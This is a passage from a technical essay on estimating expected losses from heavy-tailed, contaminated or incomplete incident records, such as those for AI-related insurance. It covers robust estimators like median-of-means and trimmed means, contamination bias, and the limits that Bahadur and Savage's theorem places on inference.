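An insurer with 1,000 recorded incidents and r = 0.1 would need about two million incidents to halve its bound. No industry is likely to collect that many comparable ones before the technology behind them changes.

Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance*, found the best rate for estimating d averages jointly, such as the average losses from several types of incident. Joint estimation adds terms proportional to √(d/n) and (d/n)^(r/(1+r)) to the error bound. Their estimator runs in a practical amount of time, but the theorem's constant is 100 million, so it establishes the rate without giving a usable margin of error.

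### What the analyst has to know

Computing the truncated mean requires values for r and u. If the assumed u is too low, the threshold is also too low and the guarantee no longer holds. If the assumed u is ten times too high, the bound grows by a factor of 4.6 when r = 0.5.

Median-of-means needs neither value. Van Parys and Zwart note that its tuning depends only on the sample size and the target failure probability, but that its error bound has a worse leading constant. The bound still contains v, so an analyst who doesn't know v can report the estimate but cannot attach a margin of error in dollars.

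The moment is used to judge the accuracy of the estimated mean, but it is harder to estimate from the same losses than the mean itself. In the example, if a loss follows a Pareto distribution with a = 1.75, its 1.5th power follows one with a tail index of 1.75/1.5, or about 1.17. By the rough calculation for plain averages in the first section, halving the typical error takes about five times as many records for the mean loss and 128 times as many for the moment. Most samples would also understate the moment.

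More sophisticated methods don't remove the difficulty. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) traces it to Bahadur and Savage's result on intervals. That result also rules out any useful test of whether the mean equals a given value, unless the analyst knows a bound on some moment.

*High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) distinguishes adapting to an unknown variance from estimating it. An estimator's error can be small whenever the variance is small, even though we cannot tell from the data how small the variance is. Median-of-means adapts to v in the same way.

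Lepski's method, which compares estimates made under a series of assumed values, adapts more easily to r than to the size of the moment. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) explains that the method needs an upper limit on the unknown quantity. The natural limit for r is 1, but a moment measured in powers of dollars has no natural limit.

Hammouda and colleagues extend their effective sample size to moments of order 1+r. The analyst again has to assume a minimum share for the moderate losses. In their construction for 200 records and δ = 0.05, the rare losses that account for much of the variance make up 1.5% of the population. A sample contains three of them on average, but about 5% of samples contain none. The rest of the data can look almost normally distributed with a small variance.

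### Adapting to an unknown r

Most current work on unknown r and u concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. These rewards closely resemble losses because an option with mostly low rewards may occasionally give an enormous one, just as a line of insurance with mostly small claims may have a rare catastrophe.

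Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, calculated how not knowing the parameters u and r affects regret. When the learner knows both, worst-case regret over T rounds grows as T^(1/(1+r)), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the learner knows r but not u, the best achievable rate is T^((1+r)/(1+2r)). Their strategy, which needs neither parameter, has a rate of T^((3+r)/(3(1+r))). For r = 0.5 and a million rounds, these expressions equal 10,000, about 32,000 and about 46,000.

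The strategy uses median-of-means, so the estimate needs no parameters. The extra regret comes from deciding how long to keep testing an option whose rare large rewards may not have appeared yet. Genalti and Metelli also prove that no strategy can guarantee regret growing more slowly than T uniformly over all r between 0 and 1. As r approaches zero, the finite-moment assumption becomes too weak to give any common rate.

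Extra assumptions can recover the faster rates, but earlier ones, such as symmetry, excluded Pareto distributions. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, propose a condition that allows them. It applies to any set of outcomes with a small total probability p, none of which typically occurs in a sample of about 1/p observations. The amount these outcomes add to the mean must be at most a constant c times the standard error for a sample of that size, with the standard error calculated from the other outcomes. A margin based on the observed spread can then also cover the unseen part of the mean. Do and Nguyen's upper limit is a trimmed mean plus 3(1+c) times a width calculated from the records left after trimming.

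For a Pareto distribution with tail index a between 1 and 2, the unseen contribution of outcomes above a high threshold, divided by the standard error, approaches √(a(2−a))/(a−1) as p shrinks. This ratio is about 0.9 at a = 1.75, 1.7 at a = 1.5 and 10 at a = 1.1, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. A single value of c can therefore cover many Pareto distributions only if their tail indices all stay at least some fixed distance above 1.

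The condition is easier to use in practice than a moment bound because c is a pure ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to name a dollar figure. The analyst still has to choose c and the largest p to which the condition applies. Do and Nguyen prove that without being given these two constants, no strategy can keep regret logarithmic in T on every problem that satisfies the condition. If a learner slowly raises its assumed constants, its regret is larger only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, but the analyst cannot tell at any given time whether the constants are large enough yet.

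### An error bound specific to each distribution

A bound based on v has to cover the worst distribution with that moment, and most distributions are easier. Dang and colleagues therefore analysed median-of-means one distribution at a time, assuming only that the mean is finite. They remove from the distribution the fraction 0.45·log(1/δ)/n of its probability that lies furthest from the mean μ. Let μ* and σ* be the mean and standard deviation of what remains. With 4.5·log(1/δ) blocks, median-of-means satisfies

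error ≤ |μ − μ*| + 3σ*·√(4.5·log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first term is the change in the mean caused by removing the rarest losses, and the second measures how much the remaining losses fluctuate. The trimmed distribution has a finite variance even when the original does not.

In the example, trimming removes the largest 0.28% of losses, those above about $28,900. This lowers the mean by $181, and σ* is about $2,150. The bound is therefore about $1,260, roughly an eighth of the $9,800 obtained from v.

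No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on all distributions at once. Dang and colleagues prove that for every distribution with a finite mean, there is another that n records cannot reliably distinguish from it. The two means differ by at least 1/32 of the error function (the bound above without the factor of 3), so an estimator that was much more accurate on one distribution would have to be less accurate on the other.

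The result covers distributions with no finite moment of order above 1, but the error can then shrink very slowly. For the distribution in Roch's notes with P(X > x) = 1/(x·(log x)²) and a mean of 3.7, multiplying the number of records by a million reduces the first term only about fivefold. Similarly, Do and Nguyen find that in bandit problems with this kind of tail, the number of observations needed to detect a difference Δ between two means grows exponentially with 1/Δ.

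The analyst cannot compute the bound from the data, because μ, μ* and σ* are properties of the true distribution. The moderate losses in the record allow a rough estimate of σ*, but the first term depends on the average size of losses above $28,900, and a sample of 1,120 contains only about three of those. If one incident in a million also cost $1 billion, the true mean would rise by about $1,000 and the first term would rise from $181 to nearly $1,200. Yet 99.9% of samples would contain no such incident, and an analyst with one of those samples would report the same estimate as before.

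## Estimating the mean from false or missing records

The guarantees so far assume that every record is an independent draw from the true loss distribution. Real loss files contain typing errors, duplicates and exaggerated claims, and they omit losses that companies did not disclose. The contamination fraction ε is the share of records that do not come from the true loss distribution. When ε is above zero, some error remains no matter how many records an analyst collects.

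### Huber's model and the adversarial model

The standard model dates from 1964, when Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, studied normally distributed data that contain a share of foreign values. As Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, write it, each record comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)·P + ε·G,

where P is the true distribution and G can be any distribution at all. With ε = 1%, each record has a 99% chance of being a genuine loss and a 1% chance of being something else, and nothing marks which is which.

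Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, use a stronger model than Huber's. An adversary who knows the true distribution and the analyst's method examines the whole sample, then changes up to a share ε of the records. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, note that this adversary can choose which genuine records to discard after seeing their values. In Huber's model the genuine records that remain are still a random sample of genuine losses, but this adversary can delete the largest ones, so the remaining records may systematically understate the true losses.

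The adversary can be hypothetical. A guarantee that holds against an adversary covers every pattern of error affecting at most a share ε of the records, from random typing mistakes to companies concealing their worst losses.

### Huber's estimator and its threshold

The sample mean is the value y that minimises the sum of squared differences between the records and y, and the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. Huber's estimator lies between them. It minimises the sum of ρ(X − y) over the records, where

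ρ(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ τ, and ρ(x) = τ·|x| − τ²/2 if |x| > τ.

Small differences therefore count quadratically and large ones linearly. The minimizing estimate is the value at which the differences add up to zero after we cap each one at τ or −τ. A false claim of $1 billion then has no more influence than one just over τ above the estimate. A very large τ gives the sample mean, and a τ close to zero gives the median.

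The best threshold falls as ε rises. For normal data with standard deviation σ, Huber's worst-case criterion gives a threshold of about 1.95σ when 1% of the records are false and 1.14σ when 10% are. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) extends the calculation to regression. With two records per parameter, the worst-case variance grows without limit as ε approaches 19.24%, even with the best threshold.

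Huber's estimator, like the earlier ones, tends to underestimate the mean loss because losses have their long tail on one side. Jaeckel observed in *Robust Estimates of Location* (1971) that theoretical work usually assumed a symmetric distribution and estimated its centre. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, by Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, allows asymmetric contamination and weighs the resulting bias against the variance, but it still assumes that the genuine records come from a normal distribution.

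The table below gives the value that Huber's estimator approaches in a very large sample of the Pareto severities from the previous section, which have a tail index of 1.75, a minimum of $1,000 and a mean of $2,333.

| Threshold τ | No false records | 1% of records are enormous false claims |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,848 | $1,870 |
| $10,000 | $2,128 | $2,230 |
| $100,000 | $2,292 | $3,302 |

With the lowest threshold, the false claims raise the estimate by only $22, but it is about 20% too low with or without them. With the highest threshold, the estimate is nearly correct when the records are clean but more than 40% too high when they include the false claims.

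### The error that more records cannot remove

In the payments example used earlier, one error in 100 costs $20,100 and the rest cost $100. Suppose an analyst accepts that up to 1% of the records may be false. The mean is then $300 if the large errors are all genuine and $100 if they are all false. The records have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least $100 in one of them.

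Chen, Gao and Ren give the general condition in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). Two distributions are indistinguishable under contamination if the probabilities they assign to any event never differ by more than ε/(1 − ε). A finite moment limits how far apart the means of two such distributions can be. If a share ε of losses lies at a distance L from the mean, it adds ε·L^(1+r) to the central moment v of order 1+r. L can therefore be at most (v/ε)^(1/(1+r)), and the share's contribution to the mean, ε·L, can be at most

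v^(1/(1+r))·ε^(r/(1+r)).

This is the contamination bias, up to a constant factor. In the payments example, r = 1 and σ is about $1,990, so the formula gives 0.1 × $1,990, or about $199, compared with the $200 gap between the two possible means.

Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Corruption*, proved that no estimator can avoid a bias of this order when the variance is infinite. The best achievable error is, up to constants,

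v^(1/(1+r))·[(log(2/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)) + ε^(r/(1+r))].

The left-hand term in the brackets is the sampling error from the previous section, which shrinks as n grows, but the contamination term doesn't depend on n. With ε = 1%, the factor ε^(r/(1+r)) is 0.10 at r = 1, 0.22 at r = 0.5 and 0.66 at r = 0.1. Cleaning up the data helps less when the tail is heavier. To halve the factor, an analyst must divide the share of false records by 4 at r = 1, by 8 at r = 0.5 and by about 2,000 at r = 0.1, which would take it from 1% to about one in 200,000.

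The sampling and contamination terms are equal when n = log(2/δ)/ε, which is 760 records for ε = 1% and δ = 0.001. In the Pareto example with 1,120 records and r = 0.5, the sampling term is about $550 and the contamination term about $630, ignoring constant factors. Collecting 100 times as many records would cut the sampling term to about $120 but leave the contamination term at $630.

Losses are too skewed for an analyst to rely on the smaller errors achievable with symmetric data. Peng and colleagues found that the smallest achievable squared error due to contamination is of order ε·σ² for general finite-variance distributions but ε²·σ² for symmetric ones. At ε = 1%, these correspond to errors of about 0.1σ and 0.01σ.

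### Median-of-means with bad records

De Juan and Mazuelas proved that median-of-means achieves the best possible rate under adversarial contamination. Each record belongs to one block, so εn bad records can spoil at most εn block averages. If there are k blocks, the median after the attack must lie between the original block averages ranked k/2 − εn and k/2 + εn. These ranks exist only if k is greater than 2εn. They then show that the block averages at these ranks are close to the true mean.

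For the optimal rate, de Juan and Mazuelas set the number of blocks to the larger of

log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/γ)² and γεn,

each rounded up, where γ is a number above 2 and no higher than 2.5 that the analyst chooses. The same choice works for finite variance, where the contamination bias is of order √ε·σ, and for any r between 0 and 1. Earlier results for median-of-means covered only finite variance, weaker contamination and samples too small for the bias to dominate.

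The theorem establishes the rate but is a poor practical guide for small samples. With n = 1,120, ε = 1%, δ = 0.001 and γ = 2.5, it requires 761 blocks, so each block holds one record and the estimator is a sample median. The constant in the finite-variance bound is about 135, which makes the guaranteed error roughly 25σ. De Juan and Mazuelas say they aimed for the right rates, not small constants. Their more general theorem, which allows any number of blocks above 2εn, gives a bound of 0.68σ with 112 blocks of ten records.

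Block size has a limit, however large the sample. With ε = 1% and γ = 2.5, the limit is 40 records. In the payments example, a block of 40 has a 67% chance of containing no $20,100 error, so the median of the block means settles at $100 as the sample grows. Even if every record is genuine, this estimate is $200 below the true mean of $300, because the blocks are kept small in case the large errors are false.

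De Juan and Mazuelas tested the rates by simulation in an appendix to the paper. They drew samples of a million records from two Pareto distributions, one with finite variance and one with infinite variance (tail indices of about 2.2 and 1.3). They replaced the largest records with copies of the smallest one and repeated this 100 times. The 95th percentile of the median-of-means error grew with ε at the rate the theorems predict. The simulations used γ = 3, which is outside the range in the optimality theorems but still gives more than 2εn blocks.

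This attack imitates hidden losses. For a simple Pareto distribution with a tail index of 4/3, the largest 1% of losses make up 32% of the mean, so replacing them causes a large error in the estimate. The simulations did not include the opposite attack, in which someone adds enormous false claims. De Juan and Mazuelas acknowledge that other attacks could cause larger errors, though those errors would not grow at a faster rate.

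### How much contamination each method can tolerate

Each theorem holds only up to some maximum share of bad records. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) analyses the trimmed mean that takes its thresholds from half the data. To allow for contamination, this estimator trims a fraction of at least 8ε at each end, where ε is the share of bad records. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this fraction must stay below one half, so ε must be below 1/16, or about 6%. De Juan and Mazuelas give the limit as 13%, but at that level the formula would trim all the records from each end.

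The ordinary trimmed mean does better. Oliveira and colleagues discard εn + log(4/δ) records from each end, rounding εn down and the logarithm up. They prove that this achieves the optimal rate even when the variance is infinite, a case that de Juan and Mazuelas list as unresolved. In large samples, ε can approach one half, although the constant depends on how close ε is. The analyst doesn't have to know r, because the bound holds for whichever moment gives the smallest error.

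Catoni's original estimator must be modified because its influence function grows without limit, so a large enough false record could move the estimate any distance. Bhatt and colleagues use a function that stops growing, which limits each record's influence. However, the analyst must supply an upper limit on the moment v, or use Lepski's method and accept a looser bound.

| Method | Largest ε, r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | Analyst supplies |
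|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, thresholds from half the data | 6% | not covered | not covered | ε, δ |
| Ordinary trimmed mean | near 50% in large samples | same | same | ε, δ |
| Median-of-means | 40% | 40% | 40% | ε, δ |
| Catoni, bounded influence | 36% | 26% | 16% | ε, δ, r, v |

Later results for median-of-means and the trimmed mean show that an estimator need not tolerate less contamination as r falls. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that every estimator must, but the decline is specific to their version of Catoni's estimator. Even an estimator with a high tolerance may not give a useful estimate. At r = 0.1 and ε = 40%, the contamination factor is 0.92, so the guaranteed error is close to the moment scale even before multiplying by the constant.

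### False claims and true catastrophes

These models fit some features of loss data well. Typing errors, wrong currencies and duplicated entries resemble Huber's model because they occur largely regardless of the size of the loss. But the models fit poorly in other respects, because they count every bad record equally, whether it is wrong by $10 or $1 billion. For expected loss, the size of the error in dollars matters far more than the number of bad records. The Lobstar Wilde incident could produce both an inaccurate record and a duplicate, because its two published values cannot both be right and a database might count the two reports as separate incidents.

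The most serious difficulty is that an exaggerated claim and a true catastrophe can look the same in the data, each a single record far above the rest. Huber's estimator caps the influence of both at the same level, the trimmed mean discards both, and median-of-means limits the effect of the blocks that contain them. The contamination bias in the theorems covers the error from discounting genuine losses, but an insurer that treats the estimate as unbiased will still tend to set its premiums too low.

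The estimate therefore depends on the assumed value of ε. The sample of 1,120 payment errors includes 11 genuine large ones. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0, the ordinary trimmed mean discards nine records at each end and returns $136. With ε = 1%, it discards 20 at each end, including all 11 large errors, and returns $100. The true mean is $300. Lugosi and Mendelson note that an upper limit on ε is enough for their guarantee, but an analyst who chooses a cautiously high limit discards more genuine catastrophes.

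Knowing where each record came from can help. Ng and colleagues studied data that arrive in batches, such as claims files from different insurers, when a share ε of whole batches is unreliable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the contamination factor for r up to 1 is then (ε/b)^(r/(1+r)), where b is the number of records in each batch. With r = 0.5, ε = 1% and 100 records per batch, the factor is 0.05 instead of 0.22. It is smaller because batch averages vary less than single losses, which makes unreliable batches easier to detect. However, the result requires all reliable batches to come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for batches from a bank and a software company, even if both use AI agents.

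### Hidden losses

Companies have the strongest reasons to conceal their most embarrassing and expensive incidents, so missing records fit the model in which an adversary inspects the data before removing some of it. Gaps in AI incident reporting could follow this pattern.

Lugosi and Mendelson show why nobody can detect such concealment from the records alone. Suppose a share ε/2 of losses exceeds M, and the adversary lowers each of those losses to M. In a large sample, this almost certainly requires changing fewer than εn records, which is within the permitted share. The altered sample looks just like an unaltered sample from a distribution in which no loss can exceed M. Any estimator must give the same answer in both cases, although the true means differ by the average amount by which losses exceed M. Lugosi and Mendelson also proved that, when the variance is finite, no attack can do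 more damage than this one, up to constant factors.

How much this matters depends on the tail index. With ε = 1%, a = 1.75 and a minimum loss of $1,000, M is about $20,600 and the mean falls by only $138, from $2,333 to $2,195. With a = 1.1, M is about $124,000 and the mean falls from $11,000 to $4,800. Both cases correspond to companies that report their worst incidents but understate the cost. If companies instead leave out the largest 0.5% of incidents, the average of the remaining losses with a = 1.1 is about $4,200.

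Robust estimators make this error worse. The record already lacks its largest losses, and trimming then removes the largest of those that are left.

### What checking the largest records would add

In the payments example, an audit could use bank statements to show whether the 11 large errors really happened, which no statistical method can determine from the amounts alone. If they did, the analyst can keep them and report the sample average, $296. If none did, the right figure is $100.

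Checking the largest records first is most useful, because small false records can't raise the average much. Suppose an auditor checks the 20 largest of 1,120 losses in the Pareto example with a = 1.75 and removes any that are false. The remaining records are typically below about $10,000. If 1% of all the records are false and undetected, they can inflate the average by at most about $100, or 4% of the mean, whereas before the audit the possible inflation had no limit. The analyst can also stop trimming the verified losses, which removes the main cause of the downward bias.

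Checking existing records can't reveal unreported losses, so the analyst needs a second source, such as court filings, reinsurers' files or payment records. If a separate search finds 40 large losses and 30 of them are already in the main record, the main record probably contains about three quarters of all large losses. The analyst could correct for the gap by counting each recorded large loss as 4/3 losses. This calculation assumes that whether a loss appears in one source is independent of whether it appears in the other. But companies that hide a loss from one source will often hide it from both, which would make the main record less complete than the overlap suggests.

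## What no estimator can learn from a sample

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption that the data cannot supply, such as a limit on a moment or on the share of false records. Better estimators would not remove this dependence. When a rare loss is missing from the record, two very different loss distributions can produce the same data, and any estimator must then return the same answer for both.

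### Two distributions with the same records

Let distribution A describe ordinary losses with a mean of a few hundred dollars. Distribution B is the same, except that each incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1 trillion instead. This raises the mean loss per incident by $1 billion.

Drawing 700 losses from A and then replacing each one with $1 trillion with probability 1/1,000 gives a sample from B. With probability 0.999 to the power 700, or 49.6%, no loss is replaced and the two samples are identical. An estimator then returns the same figure for both, and no figure can lie within $499 million of both means. The probabilities of missing the mean by at least $499 million under A and under B must therefore add up to at least 49.6%, so at least one of them is 24.8% or more.

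This argument holds for any estimator. More records help with this particular B, because a sample of 6,900 has only a 0.1% chance of omitting the $1 trillion loss. But a $10 trillion loss with probability 1 in 10,000 also adds $1 billion to the mean, and half of all samples of that size omit it.

A sample does limit how probable an unseen event can be. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from the "rule of three" used in medicine. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, then with confidence 1 − α its probability is at most about log(1/α)/n, or 3/n at 95% confidence. After 700 incidents without a $1 trillion loss, the probability of one could still be as high as 1 in 234, which would add $4.3 billion to the mean loss per incident. An analyst who wants one limit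 that holds for every unseen kind of catastrophe on a list of M has to use log(M/α)/n. With 20 kinds, the limit rises to 1 in 117.

These limits apply only to the probability of an unseen loss. The loss contributes its probability times its size to the mean, and the records contain no information about its size.

### How a bound on a moment limits the unseen part

A bound on the central moment v limits the effect of a rare loss, just as it limits contamination bias. An event of probability p can add at most about v^(1/(1+r))·p^(r/(1+r)) to the mean, or σ·√p when r = 1. This is the formula from the previous section with p in place of ε. Distribution B has a standard deviation of about $32 billion. An analyst who knew that σ was at most $1 million could rule out B, because an event with probability 1/1,000 could then cost at most about $32 million.

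The table shows the limit for three values of r when v^(1/(1+r)) is $1 million.

| r | Most that a 1-in-1,000 event can add to the mean | Most that a 1-in-1,000,000 event can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $534,000 | $285,000 |

Events too rare to appear in the record can't add much to the expected loss if the variance is finite. But if losses are only known to have a finite moment of order 1 + r, with r = 0.1, an event a thousand times rarer than another can still add more than half as much.

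The limit on what a sample can miss also explains the minimax lower bounds in the earlier sections. Lugosi and Mendelson prove the finite-variance case with two distributions that are zero except with probability p, when one gives c and the other gives −c. Their means are cp and −cp. Using the same random draws for both, the samples are identical with probability (1 − p)^n, and any estimate is then at least cp away from one of the means. Choosing p so that (1 − p)^n = 2δ makes the error at least cp with probability at least δ under one of the two distributions. That p is about log(1/(2δ))/n, and cp is about σ·√p, so

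worst-case error ≥ σ·√(log(1/(2δ))/n), approximately.

Lugosi and Mendelson choose a slightly different p, which changes only the constant. With 1,120 records and δ = 0.001, the lower bound on the error is 0.075σ, and Catoni's estimator guarantees an error of at most 0.117σ. No other method could therefore reduce the guaranteed error by much more than a third.

Devroye and colleagues prove the minimax rate for infinite variance the same way, replacing σ·√p with the limit for a moment of order 1+r. A share p of losses that the sample may have missed can distort an estimate about as much as a share ε of records that may be false, but only p shrinks as records accumulate.

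### Bahadur and Savage's theorem

Without a numerical bound of some kind, an estimate of the mean from a sample can be wrong by any amount. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved this for any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member.

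The proof generalises the $1 trillion example. The payment errors from the earlier sections have a mean of $300, and mixing in a second distribution can change this to any other mean. For example, if one incident in a million comes from a distribution with a mean of about $1 trillion, the mixture has a mean of $1 million. A sample of 1,120 records from this mixture still has a 99.9% chance of containing only ordinary payment errors. Making the second distribution rarer and its losses larger brings this chance as close to 100% as one likes, without changing the mixture's mean. Any estimate calculated from the sample therefore has almost the same distribution whether the true mean is $300 or $1 million.

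For an insurer, this has three consequences:

- Suppose a test must certify that mean severity is below some limit, and must wrongly certify a product above the limit at most 5% of the time. It will then certify a product below the limit at most 5% of the time, however safe the product is.
- A 95% upper confidence limit that is valid for every distribution in the class must be infinite in at least 95% of samples.
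- The data cannot show how wrong an estimate may be. For any rule that calculates a limit on an estimator's expected error, there are distributions under which the calculated limit is almost certainly too low.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the proofs and adds that they also rule out using a sample to set upper limits on the variance, the gap between the mean and the median, or the largest possible loss. The theorem applies even when the analyst decides after each record whether to collect another, so collecting records until the estimate looks stable does not avoid it.

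Assuming that the variance is finite doesn't help either, because the class of all distributions with finite variance also meets the three conditions. So does the class of distributions whose moments are all finite. The $1 trillion loss belongs to a distribution whose moments are all finite but very large. A numerical bound does help, such as "σ is at most $1 million" or a known range for the losses. Romano and Wolf (2000) assume a known range to build their intervals in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*.

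An interval can still be useful when the assumed bound is cautious. In *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026) construct valid intervals from a known bound on any moment of order above 2. As records accumulate, the width of the interval depends more on the actual standard deviation and less on the assumed bound. In their simulations for light-tailed data, with 1,000 records and a true σ a quarter of the assumed one, the intervals were about 0.63 times as wide as standard intervals based on the assumed value. The method applies to power-law losses only if the tail index a is above 2, and the analyst still has to justify the bound from outside the data.

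### Lower limits without assumptions about the tail

Losses can't be negative, so a rare event can't lower the mean by much, but a rare, enormous loss can raise it a lot without appearing in the sample. Without assumptions about the tail, a sample can therefore put a lower bound on the expected loss but not an upper bound. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, use this fact to test whether the mean of non-negative data exceeds a given value μ₀ without any assumption about moments.

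One of their tests has a simple interpretation as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and, for each recorded loss X, stakes a fixed fraction t of the money on a game that returns X/μ₀ for every dollar staked. The final wealth is the product over all records of

1 − t + t·X/μ₀.

If the true mean is at most μ₀, the game is not favourable, so the expected final wealth is at most $1. Zhu and Duchi proved a stronger result, conjectured in 2003. Even when the analyst sees the data first and then picks the t that would have won the most, the chance of final wealth reaching 1/α is at most α. To get a 95% lower limit on the mean, the analyst rejects every μ₀ for which the best t turns $1 into at least $20.

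For the sample of 1,120 payment errors, 11 of which cost $20,100, this gives a lower limit of about $185, compared with a sample average of $296 and a true mean of $300. The analyst can therefore be confident that mean severity is at least $185, but the same data provide no upper limit. A single very large loss raises the lower limit much less than it raises the average, because one occurrence is weak evidence about how often such losses happen. If one record in a sample of 700 were a $1 trillion loss and the rest were small, the average would be $1.4 billion but the lower limit only about $27 million.

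### Every distribution has a partner

Dang and colleagues show that a milder form of the problem remains even if an analyst excludes losses as absurd as those in these examples. For each distribution, they construct a partner that has a different mean but can't be reliably distinguished from the original using n records. No range of losses is more than twice as likely under the partner as under the original. The partner therefore introduces no new kind of loss, its variance is at most twice as large, and every moment that was finite stays finite.

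The construction starts from the trimmed distribution in their error bound for median-of-means. There are then two cases:

- If trimming changes the mean by more than the typical sampling error of the trimmed losses, the partner is a mixture of three parts original and one part trimmed distribution. Its extreme losses are about a quarter less frequent.
- Otherwise, the partner multiplies the original probabilities by a factor that rises or falls steadily with the size of the loss, within the range 0 to 2, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

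For a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1 and a minimum loss of 1, trimming with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 removes losses above about 190. This lowers the mean from 11 to 4.5, so the mixture applies. The partner has a mean of 9.4. On average, 1,000 records contain 3.1 losses above 190 under the original distribution and 2.3 under the partner.

The two distributions differ only in how often losses exceed 190, so the best possible test is to count those losses. If both distributions are equally likely beforehand, this test is right only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer would need far more than 1,000 incidents to detect the 15% difference in their means.

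Assuming that more moments are finite can't rule out these partner distributions, because any moment that is finite for the original is also finite for its partner. Dang and colleagues conclude that progress requires assumptions about the distribution's shape, such as symmetry.

### What a typical sample shows when a = 1.1

These arguments concern the worst distribution in a class. But most samples from an ordinary Pareto distribution also give too low an average (see the first section), and robust estimators make this worse.

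In a sample of 1,000 losses with a = 1.1 and a minimum of 1, the largest loss is below x with probability (1 − x^(−1.1))^1000. Setting this to one half gives a median largest loss of about 745. By the formula in the first section, losses above 745 account for 745^(−0.1), or 52%, of the mean, but half of all samples contain none of them. Samples without such losses have an average of about 5.3 in expectation, while the true mean is 11.

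The median sample average is about 6. The average usually reaches 11 only if the sample includes a loss of roughly 5,000 or more, and only about 8% of samples do. As n grows, the share of samples whose average falls below the true mean approaches 1/a for any tail index a between 1 and 2. This limit is 57% for a = 1.75 and 91% for a = 1.1.

The few samples with an enormous loss have high averages that offset these low ones, but truncation and median-of-means remove much of this effect. The ordinary trimmed mean with δ = 0.001 discards the nine largest and nine smallest of the 1,000 losses, and typically returns about 3.9. Median-of-means with 50 blocks of 20 typically returns about 3.8. As in the payments example, most blocks contain no very large loss, and the median does not depend on how large the other block averages are.

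Both methods give much more stable estimates than the plain average, but those estimates are usually too low by almost two thirds. The methods' guarantees still hold, because an error of 7 is well within the bounds for such a heavy tail. An insurer that used either estimate as the expected loss would charge about a third of the right amount, and in most years it would see no sign of the error.

More data reduces this error very slowly. The gap between the median block average and the true mean shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−(1−1/a)), where m is the number of records per block. With a = 1.1, increasing the sample from 1,000 records (50 blocks of 20) to 100,000 (50 blocks of 2,000) raises the typical estimate from 3.8 to 6.4.

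### Estimates of an infinite mean

If a is 1 or less, the estimators return finite numbers, but they depend mainly on the analyst's settings. When a is below 1, the sum of m losses typically grows in proportion to m^(1/a), because the largest few losses dominate it, so the average of a block of m losses grows as m^(1/a − 1). For a = 0.7, making the blocks ten times larger multiplies the typical block average by about 10^0.43, or 2.7. The growth is slightly faster when blocks are small.

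| Tail index a | True mean | Median block average, 20 records | 200 records | 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 1 | infinite | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | infinite | 13 | 40 | 110 |

The values are approximate and assume a minimum loss of 1. Checking whether the estimate rises as the blocks grow would probably reveal the infinite mean for a = 0.7. But the estimates in the first two rows rise at similar rates, although one distribution has a mean of 11 and the other has an infinite mean. With 1,000 records there are only five blocks of 200, so chance variation would hide the difference between those rates.

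The trimmed mean behaves similarly. For a = 0.7 and a very large sample, trimming 5% at each end gives 6.7, trimming 1% gives 14.7, and trimming 0.1% gives 42.8. Each figure is a good estimate of the average of the losses that remain after trimming, but none estimates the expected loss. No amount of data would make the choice of how much to trim less arbitrary.

Chen and Wang describe a recent theorem about independent Pareto losses with a at most 1, which have an infinite mean. The average of several such losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any threshold. With a = 0.7, the median is 2.7 for a single loss and 13 for the average of 20. When the mean is finite, averaging can't raise the probability at every threshold, because the average and the single loss must have the same mean. Chen and Wang recommend that analysts who cannot exclude an infinite mean use methods based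 on ranked data, such as quantiles, instead of moments.

### Dependent records

Everything above assumes that the records are independent. But incidents often share a cause, such as one software fault or one attack, and many may come from customers of the same AI model.

Suppose the variance is finite and 1,000 incidents fall into 20 groups of 50. Losses in different groups are independent, but any two in the same group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average then includes a covariance term for every pair in a group. With g incidents per group and correlation ρ, it equals

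(σ²/n)·(1 + (g − 1)·ρ).

The factor in brackets is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the average is as variable as an average of 1,000/25.5, or about 39, independent losses. Its typical error is about five times what the analyst would calculate by assuming independence. Collecting more incidents from the same groups hardly helps, because 20 groups with a correlation of 0.5 never provide more information about the mean than 20/0.5 = 40 independent losses, however large the groups become.

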